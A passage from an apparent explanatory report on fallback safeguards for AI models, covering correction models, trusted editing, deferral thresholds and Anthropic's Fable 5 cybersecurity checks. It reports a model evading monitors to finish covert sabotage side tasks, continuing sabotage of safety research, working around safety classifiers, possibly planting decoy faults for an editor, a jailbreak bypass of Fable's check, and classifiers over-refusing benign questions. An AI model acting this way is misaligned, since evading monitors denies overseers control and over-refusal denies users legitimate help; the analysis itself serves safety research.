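Ji and colleagues built correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and attached each of them to eleven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. For safety, they used 700 prompts from each of two collections, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. GPT-4 and human annotators compared the answers before and after correction, and the researchers reported net wins:

$$\omega = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{ties}}$$

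A score of +27% could mean that correction improved 40 answers in 100, worsened 13 and made no difference to 47. It does not mean 27% fewer harmful answers. A corrected answer can be judged better than the original and still be harmful.

These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter corrector, averaged over the two safety collections:

| Primary model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
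| GPT-4 | +17.5% | +26.9% |
| Claude 2 | +63.9% | +36.2% |
| Alpaca 7B | +36.6% | +58.9% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | −0.7% | +3.3% |
| Average of all eleven | +21.9% | +23.8% |

(The summary of the work gives a much higher average for helpfulness, 68.9%. That number comes from tests of empathy and of summarising conversations.)

The gain depended heavily on which model wrote the draft. Alpaca, which had no safety training, improved a great deal. Llama 2 70B Chat was already cautious, so there was little to correct. The corrector did little harm to performance on other tasks. GPT-4's results in coding, general knowledge and mathematics each rose by less than 2%, while its result on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell by 1.2%.

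Aligner also usually did better than two self-correction methods, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. It scored higher on harmlessness for three of the four primary models, including GPT-4, where it scored +26.9% against +15.3% for the better self-correction method. But GPT-4 was more helpful when it corrected itself, at +26.6% against +17.5%. This is roughly what one would expect if a separate editor is better at catching harm and the stronger model is better at improving its own content.

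The corrections were often large. On average, they made GPT-4's answers about 60% longer and more than tripled the length of Claude 2's, while Llama 2 70B's answers became about a quarter shorter. Part of the growth came from refusals, to which Aligner added information and warnings. This helps when the refusal was needless, but when it was justified, a small model is adding content to an answer that was already safe. The editor can also write badly. When a user proudly mentioned building a shelf from odd parts, Llama 2 70B gave a good reply, but the largest Aligner copied much of it and then added a rambling sentence that stopped making sense.

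Aligner had two other limits as a template for safety fallback. It processed every answer, flagged or not, so each request required running a second model. The paper also left long conversations to future work.

### Later correction models

Aligner waits for the complete answer, while *Stream Aligner* (2025) works sentence by sentence, copying each acceptable sentence and rewriting the others. This approach suits products that display text as the model writes it. The likely drawback is that the corrector has to approve the opening of an answer before the rest is written.

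*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a separate corrector for each of six types of harm, such as social bias or violence. A router classifies the draft by type of harm and passes it to the matching corrector. The router and correctors are small sets of extra weights attached to the primary model, so they can reuse computation from writing the draft, which shortens the user's wait. However, the system handles only one type of harm per answer. The correctors also share most of their weights with the primary model, so this method is closer to self-correction than Aligner was, and the correctors may miss the same problems the primary model does.

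Perhaps their most useful result is that ordinary versions of IBM's Granite models, with no training in correction, did about as well as the trained correctors. If that holds more widely, developers can instruct a capable model to edit without needing a training set like Aligner's.

Two other 2026 studies support this. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, a small commercial model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, rewrote bad medical advice to be accurate while keeping its format and approximate length. A judge model scored how bad the advice was from 0 to 100, and the average fell from 81.0 to 1.7. Only 14 rewrites, or 0.8%, still scored above 50. The purpose was to clean up training data, and the rewriter knew that every answer was bad, so the study tested repair but not detection. Even 0.8% can matter at scale. The invented service described earlier would correctly flag 9,500 harmful requests out of a million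 each day, and at the same rate, 76 of the rewritten answers would still be bad.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, studied whether people could understand the reports that AI agents write after long tasks. They had an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, edit the reports using the request and the full record of the agent's work. The share of unusable reports fell from 52% to 36%, and from 72% to 47% for those by Claude Opus 5. Factual errors and omissions fell from 1.41 to 1.13 per report. So a model below the frontier can improve a frontier model's writing, at least when it can check the underlying record. But simply giving the original agents explicit requirements for their reports reduced errors and omissions slightly more, to 1.07 per report.

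An edit can also pass a safety check by changing what the request was for. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that finds the words that make a prompt look unsafe and replaces them with safer ones. The same method could apply to answers, though the paper tests it on prompts. On average, 60.7% of the prompts became acceptable to a second guard model. One of these, a request for the best ways "to cause the end of the world", became a request for the best ways "to understand the concept of the universe", which counts as a success but is no use to the person who asked.

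An editor's judgement can be wrong in either direction, and a system could take this into account. The method in *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) does so while the answer is being written, by blending the primary model's word predictions with those of a safer model and weighting each by how reliable it seems. On difficult pairs of models, this improved performance by up to 50% over existing methods.

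### Trusted editing

In all of these systems, the faults in the draft are accidental, but a developer may also worry that the primary model hides faults deliberately. The field of AI control designs safeguards meant to work even if it does. In one of these, called *trusted editing*, a weaker but trusted model edits the work of a stronger, untrusted one. "Trusted" means roughly that the developer has good reason to believe the model will not try to cause harm.

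The trusted model is usually the weaker one because developers find it easier to rule out elaborate deception in a less capable system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, suggests that the previous generation of AI could oversee the next. It says that when a monitor finds a suspicious action, the system can substitute an action from a more trusted model, or ask the original model for several alternatives and use the least suspicious. Trusted editing applies the first of these options to part of an answer.

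A stronger model can probably write faults that a weaker editor cannot recognise, and Shah and colleagues expect oversight to become harder as the gap in ability grows. They recommend testing AI overseers by planting artificial faults in real work and counting how many the overseers report. Testing an editor this way would give an estimate of $d$, the share of faults it catches. The estimate could be too high if the planted faults are easier to find than those a capable model would hide.

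They also warn that a powerful model may be able to predict what a safe fallback will do and plan around it. With editing, the model could write a draft that still does what it wanted after correction. It might even include an obvious fault as a decoy, so that the editor fixes that fault and misses a subtler one. Replacement prevents this because the trusted model never receives the draft.

### A long program with one bad function

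Suppose the hospital administrator asks for a program that lists every server and reports which ones lack last week's patch. The primary model writes 80 functions. A check flags one of them because it sends a copy of the server list to an unknown outside address. A trusted editor could proceed like this:

1. It reads the request, the program and the flagged function.
2. It rewrites that function to save the list on the hospital's own disk, and keeps the same inputs and outputs so that the other 79 still work.
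3. The system runs the program's tests.
4. The check examines the whole edited program again.

The administrator keeps nearly all of the stronger model's work. Anyone reviewing the change has perhaps twenty new lines to read. A substitute that started over might have produced a program with fewer features and more bugs.

The other 79 functions are still a risk, because ordinary-looking code can hide a fault. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) had ten models write 9,100 short programs for everyday tasks, such as refunding a customer, and then simulated crashes at awkward moments. Of the database code that survived every crash under one common setting, 54% left the data half-updated under another. Under the second setting, a crash in the middle of a refund could cause the customer to be refunded twice. Some of the code used a standard Python construction that most reviewers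 would expect to prevent this, but it gives no protection under that setting. The models made these mistakes unintentionally, but a model trying to hide a fault could imitate them.

Mahmud and colleagues also asked the ten models to repair 265 faulty programs, counting a repair only if the new code worked and passed every crash test under both settings. Strong models fixed nearly all of the programs, while the smaller ones that the researchers ran on their own machines fixed about half at best. That is discouraging for trusted editing, where the editor is the weaker model by design. The researchers also told the models that testing had found a fault, an advantage that an editor may lack.

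### An essay with a harmful plan

Now suppose the primary model has written a persuasive essay urging parents to stop their child's leukaemia treatment and rely on a special diet. Every paragraph supports that harmful conclusion. The introduction builds distrust of doctors, the middle presents invented recoveries, and the ending explains how to deal with worried relatives.

Deleting the invented recoveries would remove the most blatant lies but might make the essay more believable. Adding a warning at the end would leave the argument intact. If the editor removes everything that serves the plan, nothing remains except perhaps the formatting, and the editor has to write a different essay about childhood leukaemia. This amounts to replacing the answer, except that the editor also has to read the draft and might carry over some of its claims.

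In one of Aligner's published examples, a user asked how to physically traumatise someone without being arrested, and Alpaca listed several kinds of assault. The corrector replaced the whole list with advice to communicate respectfully, a good answer that kept nothing from the draft.

### When editing beats replacement

Let $U_p$ be the usefulness of the primary model's answer without its fault, $U_s$ the usefulness of an answer by the second model, and $k$ the share of the draft that survives editing. Let $m_e$ and $m_r$ be the chances that the edited answer and the replacement are harmful, and $H$ the cost of that harm. If usefulness is spread evenly through the answer, editing is better when

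$$k\,(U_p - U_s) > (m_e - m_r)\,H$$

For the hospital program, $k$ is 79/80. If the two programs are worth 100 and 60 points, editing gains about 39.5 points. For a harm that subtracts 10,000 points, editing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of that harm by less than 0.4 percentage points. For the essay, $k$ is close to zero, so editing gains almost nothing.

Three conditions follow from this:

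- **The fault is local.** Otherwise $k$ is small. It also helps if the draft has natural boundaries, like the functions of a program, so that a change in one place does not break another.
- **The editor can recognise the fault.** A flag that identifies the passage helps considerably. A flag on the answer as a whole leaves the editor to find the problem.
- **The system can check the rest.** Tests can do this for some faults in a program, and source documents for some factual claims. Without such a check, $m_e$ is unknown, which matters most when the primary model may be hiding something.

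Severity alone is a poor guide to whether an answer should be edited or discarded. *Carolina Guide* (2026), an assistant for questions about university policy, automatically corrects drafts with minor violations and rejects those with major ones. This rule is simple to run, but some major faults are easy to fix. An editor could correct a lethal dose in an otherwise sound medical answer by changing one number. Mild prejudice throughout an essay is less serious but much harder to edit out.

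A system can also edit the answer once, run the check on the complete result, and have the substitute model write a new answer from scratch if the result fails. Editing repeatedly until the answer passes would be riskier, for the same reason that repeated retries are.

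## Deciding when to substitute

Replacement and editing both start when a check flags a request, so a developer has to decide how suspicious a request must look to be flagged. Since at least 1970, statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a classifier must either give its best guess or decline to answer.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a bank's scanner gives an 85% probability that a handwritten digit is a 7. It can record a 7 or hand the cheque to a clerk. If a misread digit counts as a loss of 1 and the clerk's time as a loss of $c$, recording the 7 has an expected loss of 0.15. The scanner should therefore hand over the cheque if $c$ is 0.1 and record the 7 if $c$ is 0.2.

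This is Chow's rule, which C. Chow published in 1970. In the form that *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives, a classifier should reject a case $x$ when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \leq 1 - c$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that label $y$ is correct. This form treats all errors as equally bad. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states a more general one, in which the classifier rejects a case once the expected loss from answering reaches $c$. The general form can also cover a language model's answers, which don't come from a short list of labels but can still do more or less damage.

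### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a penalty to passing a case along, regardless of how well the next party will handle it. But a clerk who misreads one digit in ten is worth consulting less often than one who misreads one in a thousand. *Learning to defer* accounts for this by making the penalty depend on the expert's own decisions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with introducing the problem.

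*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring to an expert as a fixed $\beta$, plus $\alpha$ if the expert is wrong. For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.05, and the classifier would get a case wrong 12% of the time, for an expected cost of 0.12. If the expert errs on 10% of such cases, deferring has an expected cost of 0.15, so the classifier should keep the case. If the expert's error rate is 2%, that cost falls to 0.07 and the classifier should defer.

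Nobody knows these error rates in advance. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to learn a classifier and a deferral rule from past cases that include the expert's decisions. Deferral is a yes-or-no choice, so a small change in the model's weights usually changes no decisions and doesn't show how to improve the weights. Researchers therefore train on a smoother surrogate for the true loss, and much of the later theory is about which surrogates still lead to the best rule.

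The theory now covers cases with several experts, which is closer to the situation of a developer with a list of possible substitute models. Researchers have also begun to apply it to language models. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent work on allocating questions among language models, on attacks against deferral rules, and on conditions that change over time.

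### Why confidence can mislead

A simpler approach is to defer whenever the first model is unsure. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied this in cascades, where a cheap model goes first and a more expensive one takes over some cases. They proved that the best rule defers when

$$P(\text{second model right} \mid x) - P(\text{first model right} \mid x) > c$$

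where $c$ is the cost of running the second model. Suppose $c$ is 0.05. On one question the first model has a 60% chance of being right and the second 55%. On another the chances are 80% and 97%. A rule that defers whenever confidence is below 70% hands over the question that the first model handles better, and keeps the one that the second model would almost certainly get right.

Substituting when the first model's confidence is low works well if the second model is about equally reliable on everything. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested a case where it isn't. Their first model recognised all kinds of images, while their second had trained on every dog picture in the collection but as few as 2% of the others. The confidence rule sent the second model pictures of other things, which it was bad at recognising. Comparing the two models' confidence worked much better, but it required running both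 on every picture.

Using confidence to decide when to defer also worked badly when some training labels were random. Neither model could do better than chance on the affected images, so deferring only wasted computation. Confidence also failed when the test images had a different mix of categories from the training images.

To address this, the researchers added a small network that uses only the first model's output to predict whether the second would do better. It usually helped in these settings. When the second model's errors were harder to predict, though, even a very small network could memorise its training examples and do worse on new ones.

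A model's confidence that its answer is correct is also a poor guide to whether the answer is harmful. Higher confidence may even mean a more harmful answer, since a model that is 99% confident its exploit will work is more dangerous than one that is guessing. A safety check has to estimate the chance of harm instead. It still has to compare both models, because flagging an answer helps only if the substitute's answer would be better overall.

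### Three choices and two thresholds

Assign some invented values to the possible outcomes, where a higher number is better:

| Request | Primary model answers | Substitute answers | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Harmful | −1,000 | −100 | 0 |

The substitute is somewhat less useful than the primary model and much less dangerous. If $p$ is the chance that a request is harmful, the expected values are

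$$\text{primary: } 10(1-p) - 1000p = 10 - 1010p$$

$$\text{substitute: } 7(1-p) - 100p = 7 - 107p$$

and zero for refusal. The substitute beats the primary model when $7 - 107p > 10 - 1010p$, which means that $p$ is above $3/903$, or about 0.33%. Refusal beats the substitute when $p$ is above $7/107$, or about 6.5%. If the developer had no substitute, refusal would beat the primary model once $p$ passed $10/1010$, or 0.99%.

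So having a substitute makes it rational to flag more requests. A flag that leads to refusal costs a harmless user 10 points, while one that leads to substitution costs 3, and a cheaper mistake is worth risking on weaker evidence. The change can be large. Take 10,000 requests in four groups:

| Requests | Chance of harm | Primary | Substitute | Refusal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,600 | 0.05% | 9.50 | 6.95 | 0 | Primary |
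| 300 | 0.6% | 3.94 | 6.36 | 0 | Substitute |
| 80 | 3% | −20.30 | 3.79 | 0 | Substitute |
| 20 | 30% | −293.00 | −25.10 | 0 | Refusal |

The check should flag the last 100 requests if refusal is the only alternative, but 400 if a substitute is available, which raises the trigger rate from 1% to 4%.

The 80 people in the third group gain because they get an answer instead of a refusal. The 300 in the second group get a weaker answer than before. About 298 of them are harmless and lose 3 points each, or roughly 895 in total, while expected harm falls by 1,620 points. The second group accounts for about 70% of the overall improvement, but its members are worse off, and the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have been victims of an attack. A developer who describes substitution purely as a kindness to users who would have been refused leaves out the second group.

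The thresholds have a general form. Let $U_p$ and $U_s$ be the usefulness of the two models' answers to a harmless request, and $H_p$ and $H_s$ the damage they do on a harmful one. Then

$$\text{substitute above } \frac{U_p - U_s}{(U_p - U_s) + (H_p - H_s)}, \qquad \text{refuse above } \frac{U_s}{U_s + H_s}$$

There is room for substitution between the two only if $U_s/U_p$ is greater than $H_s/H_p$, meaning the substitute keeps a larger share of the primary model's usefulness than of its harmfulness. The substitute in the example keeps 70% of the usefulness and 10% of the harm. If it also kept 70% of the harm, all three thresholds would be 0.99%, and a developer might as well refuse.

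Claude's apps roughly follow this arrangement. Fable's check sets the first threshold, and Opus's own safeguards set the second. The API fits it less well because fallback is optional there. If Anthropic uses the same threshold for everyone and sets it low because a fallback exists, developers without a fallback get too many refusals. At a 0.6% chance of harm, for example, they get 0 points from a refusal when the primary model's answer would have been worth 3.94.

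### Anthropic's safety margin

In the example, a request right at the substitution threshold has about a 1 in 300 chance of being harmful. Nearly everyone whose request the check flags at that level has done nothing wrong, but flagging these requests is still correct because missing a harmful one is much worse than substituting an answer unnecessarily. These false positives would remain even if the check estimated every probability perfectly.

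Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, because of the safety margin, a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but accepted that so it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

Anthropic illustrates the margin with diagrams, not probabilities, so nobody can check whether it matches particular values for harm and usefulness. Its direction does match the formula, though. A more capable primary model does more damage when someone misuses it, and doubling $H_p$ to 2,000 in the example lowers the substitution threshold from 0.33% to 0.16%. But a more capable model is usually also more useful, so each false positive loses more value. If the value of its answers to harmless requests also rises from 10 points to 12, the threshold goes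 back up to 0.26%.

Anthropic also uses the margin as a buffer against jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get around a safeguard. A minor jailbreak may get a request past a check that should have caught it, but if the request was in the margin, it was probably harmless anyway. This reason for a low threshold is separate from ordinary uncertainty, which doesn't call for an extra buffer. The expected values are linear in $p$, so a check that gives equal weight to a 0.1% and a 0.3% chance of harm should act as if the chance were 0.2%. An extra buffer makes sense if the check tends to underestimate danger or attackers can push its estimates down.

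### Four categories of cybersecurity request

After Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic described the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers try to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, moving stolen data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
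| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already can | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Installing patches, analysing logs, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from false positives in the margin |

The hospital administrator's question about a known flaw and last week's patch is benign. If the check flags it anyway, the question has fallen within the margin.

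The categories account for both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as those for evading detection, so a person who asks about one may well have a legitimate purpose. Anthropic blocks these techniques because they help attackers far more than defenders and can do a great deal of damage.

For high-risk dual-use requests, the text alone is often not enough to decide whether to substitute. A professional tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words and differ only in identity and authorisation. Verifying who is asking helps because it changes $p$. If 2% of all people who ask for a certain exploit are dangerous, the system should substitute under the example's thresholds. If only 0.1% of verified professionals who ask for it are dangerous, their requests should go to the primary model.

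The rule on finding flaws depends on the difference in harm, $H_p - H_s$. If many available models can find a flaw, keeping Fable from finding it does little to stop an attacker but deprives defenders of its help. As $H_p - H_s$ approaches zero, the substitution threshold approaches 100%, so a flag can't be worthwhile however suspicious the user looks.

Anthropic later redrew this line. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version that preceded the current 5.2, says that the model lets everyone look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute commercial software. Attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders are more likely to have the source. Having the source is therefore evidence that the user is a defender, and it's easier to observe than whether another model could find the same flaw. This evidence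 is weak when the software is open source, because anyone can download the code.

### What the Fable 5.1 coverage tests measured

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity check is itself a cascade. A probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The decision to block depends on both results. Running the expensive classifier on only part of the traffic saves money, but harmful requests that the probe misses never reach the classifier.

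Anthropic tested whether this system blocks what its policy says it should:

- **Harmful requests.** The researchers measured the share of harmful examples that the check flagged, across prohibited use and high-risk dual use. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives the result as 100%.
- **Finding flaws.** They sampled real traffic about finding vulnerabilities and had a language model grade it. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive, source-code work than Fable 5 had. Its result was slightly better than that of Opus 5 at launch, but probably within the noise. Sonnet 5, a smaller model with its own safeguards, failed to catch all of the forbidden work on compiled programs.
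- **Defensive coding.** They sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and a language model picked out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 without losing coverage of the harmful examples. Because the model is more capable in cybersecurity, Anthropic still chose a wider safety margin than it would otherwise have needed. Part of the improvement on vulnerability finding comes from the policy change, since the check no longer has to block work on source code.

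If a check scores 100% on 300 examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. A test that every setting passes also doesn't help a developer choose between them. The defensive sample came from users of older models, and people may bring harder or more unusual work to a stronger model. Most importantly, these tests measure whether the check's decisions match Anthropic's categories. They don't measure how often requests with a given score turn out to be harmful, which a developer needs to know to apply the expected-value rule.

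### Estimating the chance of harm

A check is *calibrated* if its scores match actual frequencies. For example, 3 in 1,000 of the requests it scores at 0.3% should be harmful. Chow's rule depends on calibration. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. They proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data. A developer could similarly set one threshold for biology and another for cybersecurity.

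The estimated probability of harm doesn't have to be perfectly calibrated everywhere because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, the decision depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. Confusing a 20% chance of harm with a 60% chance doesn't matter if the system should refuse the request either way. But the substitution threshold lies at a very low probability, where errors are hard to detect. If the check is well calibrated, about three of every 1,000 requests that score close to 0.33% will be harmful. If it overestimates the danger threefold, about one will be. Chance could easily account for that difference, and counting the harmful requests requires someone to establish the intent behind all 1,000.

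Many checks produce only a flag, and how likely a flag is to be correct depends on the base rate of real problems. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports realistic figures for one such check, in which Claude Fable 5 judged each conversation right after responding. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can also be wrong. Anthropic uses Claude's judgements to monitor for misuse.

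Suppose, however, that a check had the same 78% and 1% rates for real harm. A flag would multiply the odds of harm by 78. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a flagged request has a 7.2% chance of being harmful, and the system should refuse under the example's thresholds. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.77%, and the substitute should answer. At 1 in 50,000, the chance is 0.16%, and the system should ignore the flag and deliver the primary model's answer.

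A developer can avoid using the probabilities by limiting how often the check may reject. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* proposes a method that sets separate limits on rejections for the two classes. A developer could likewise decide to flag at most 1% of harmless requests and catch as much harm as possible within that limit. This is easier to carry out and explain, but choosing the 1% still requires the same judgement about how bad each kind of error is.

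### Disputes about the costs

The thresholds are sensitive to that judgement. Changing one value at a time in the example gives these results:

| Change | Substitute above | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 6.5% |
| Primary model's harm is 10,000, not 1,000 | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| Substitute's harm is 500, not 100 | 0.60% | 1.4% |
| Substitute's answer is worth 9, not 7 | 0.11% | 8.3% |
| Substitute's answer is worth 3, not 7 | 0.77% | 2.9% |

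Reasonable people's estimates of the harm from a successful cyberattack, or of how much of the blame belongs to the model's answer, could easily differ by a factor of ten, and their thresholds would then differ by about the same factor. A better substitute justifies flagging more outputs, so improvements in older models don't necessarily lower the trigger rate.

Some flags are hard to defend even when the check is meant to prevent severe harm. In June 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Its article *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gave "What is protein?" as an example of a flagged question. Flagging this question is a mistake because Fable's answer is practically no more dangerous than an older model's, even though a biological attack would be catastrophic.

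Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, two months after launch, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* shows that the safeguards still block a margin of probably benign requests. Anthropic had therefore concluded either that most of the original blocks were not worthwhile or that an improved check made them unnecessary.

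People also disagree about what to compare substitution with. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative to falling back to Opus about 5% of the time was using Opus all of the time. With the example's values, harmless users would get an average of 9.85 points with 5% substitution and 7 points with Opus alone. That is a good argument for releasing Fable with a strict check instead of withholding it, but it helps much less in choosing the threshold, because almost any trigger rate below 100% would be better than Opus alone. Mowshowitz also wanted Anthropic to work toward a trigger rate of 1% and then 0.1%.

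### Attackers change the probabilities

People who want a harmful answer learn what the check flags and reword their requests, so the share of harmful requests at each score depends on where the developer puts the threshold. The derivation doesn't account for this. It treats $p$ as a fact about a request that doesn't change with the threshold, like the chance that a smudged digit is a 7.

The 300 requests in the earlier example each have a 0.6% chance of harm, so 1.8 are harmful on average. Suppose half of the attackers in this group learn to write requests that score as low as ordinary ones. The remaining requests now have a 0.30% chance of harm, just under the substitution threshold. A developer who recalculates from recent traffic would conclude that these flags are no longer worthwhile, even though the chance of harm fell partly because of them, and would send the whole group back to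 the primary model. The attackers could then stop disguising their requests, the chance of harm would return to 0.6%, and the developer would have to start flagging again.

The safety margin can still catch a disguised request if the disguise lowers its score only a little, but it offers no protection against a jailbreak that makes a request for ransomware look like a question about spreadsheets. Fixed test sets can't show how often attackers manage this, so Anthropic also ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1, with up to 400 calls to the model per attempt. The attacker learned when the check had blocked it and could go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Mowshowitz gives its success rate as 4.5%, compared with 4.6% against Fable 5. The rate is per attempted attack, not per request, so it doesn't contradict the perfect score on fixed examples, but it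 is a better guide to what a persistent person might achieve.

To set a threshold that will keep working, a developer would need to know how many harmful requests people would send if the check were looser. Ordinary logs don't contain that number because they record only what people chose to send under the current check.

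## What makes the substitute safer

In the expected-value calculations, the damage figure was 100 points for the substitute and 1,000 for the primary model. For a real pair of models, a developer has to show that such a gap exists, and the evidence needed depends on the kind of harm. Developers call a model "safer" for at least three reasons.

### Three meanings of "safer"

A model can be safer because it is less capable. Opus 4.8 took over Fable 5's flagged cybersecurity requests because it could give an attacker less help, not because it behaved better. At launch, Anthropic rated both models' levels of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse, as low and similar.

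A substitute can also be safer because it handles the topic better, rather than because it lacks an ability. ChatGPT, for example, moved distressed users from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. According to the OpenAI statement reproduced in Willison (2025), the aim was to deliver answers that follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

A model can also be *more trusted*, meaning the developer has better evidence that it won't act against the people overseeing it. Trusted editing relies on this property.

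These meanings correspond to three sources of harm that Shah and colleagues distinguish. In misuse, the user is the adversary, so the developer wants a less capable model. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary, so the developer wants a model it can trust. Mistakes involve no adversary, because the system does harm without realising it. One remedy Shah and colleagues list for mistakes is to make AI systems more capable, whereas Claude's fallback responds to misuse by switching to a less capable model.

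A model can be safer than another in some ways and less safe in others. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports its own tests of hacking ability and a test of trustworthiness by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute placed each model partway through a session in which it seemed to have already started sabotaging AI safety research, then counted how often it actively continued the sabotage. Mythos 5 in the table is the same model as Fable 5, without the extra safeguards.

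| Model | Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 0.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 22 | 0.8% |

Opus 4.8 is the safest of the three models when the concern is hackers, but Opus 5 is the safest when it is sabotage by the model itself. The sabotage figures are weaker evidence because all the models, when asked, could reliably tell the institute's tests from real use, so a model might have behaved well because it recognised the test.

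Newer models aren't always better on a given topic, either. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) reported some regressions in its responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm. New instructions in the Claude app largely dealt with these regressions, but a developer using the API would have to write similar ones. Without such instructions, an older Opus model might be the better choice for a distressed user.

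### The argument for substitution

Suppose a developer claims that its product is safer with substitution than if the primary model answered everything. The claim rests on three premises:

1. The check catches the dangerous requests.
2. On exactly those requests, the substitute does less harm than the primary model.
3. Switching models adds no new hazard.

Let $M$ be the number of harmful requests, $r$ the share that the check catches, and $N$ the total harm that switching itself causes. $H_p$ and $H_s$ are again the harm from the two models' answers, here averaged over the caught requests. Then

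$$\text{net harm prevented} = rM(H_p - H_s) - N$$

The premises don't all have to be perfectly true. A check that misses some requests still helps, and a small new hazard is acceptable if the swap prevents much more harm. But the substitute has to be safer on the requests the check catches. Suppose the check catches 95 of 100 harmful requests, both models would help equally with those 95, and only the primary model could help with the other five. The swap then prevents no harm, even though the check catches most harmful requests and the primary model is more dangerous on average.

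### Whether the check catches the dangerous requests

Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe. One kind shows that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm. The other assumes the system has that ability and shows that skilled testers couldn't get past the safeguards to use it. Fable's check needs the second kind. Such tests can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but Shah and colleagues say more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

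Substitution makes the safety case depend less on the safeguards. Once the check has flagged a request, the developer can argue that the substitute lacks the dangerous ability, since no wording can extract an exploit that the model doesn't know how to write. Removing the ability from the primary model would be better, but Shah and colleagues report that this has proved technically hard to achieve and might damage too many useful abilities. An older model that never had the ability is a crude but available alternative.

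A further objection is that the model itself may get around the check without any help from the user. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers to finish users' tasks. These and some related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

In a test described in the same document, researchers gave Mythos 5.1 a legitimate job on a Linux machine and told it to also complete a harmful side task, such as weakening a firewall rule, without raising suspicion. Opus 4.8 monitored the full record, including Mythos 5.1's reasoning. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in about 22% of attempts with extended reasoning off, and 13% with it on. The researchers had searched for the instructions that produced the most stealth, so these rates don't estimate how often the model would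 do this in ordinary use. But they suggest that a check built from a weaker model could miss a fair number of attempts if the primary model tried to evade it.

### Whether the substitute does less harm

Even when the check works, the swap protects people only where the two models' abilities differ. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 showed this.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its check and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to both models on June 12. The controls barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

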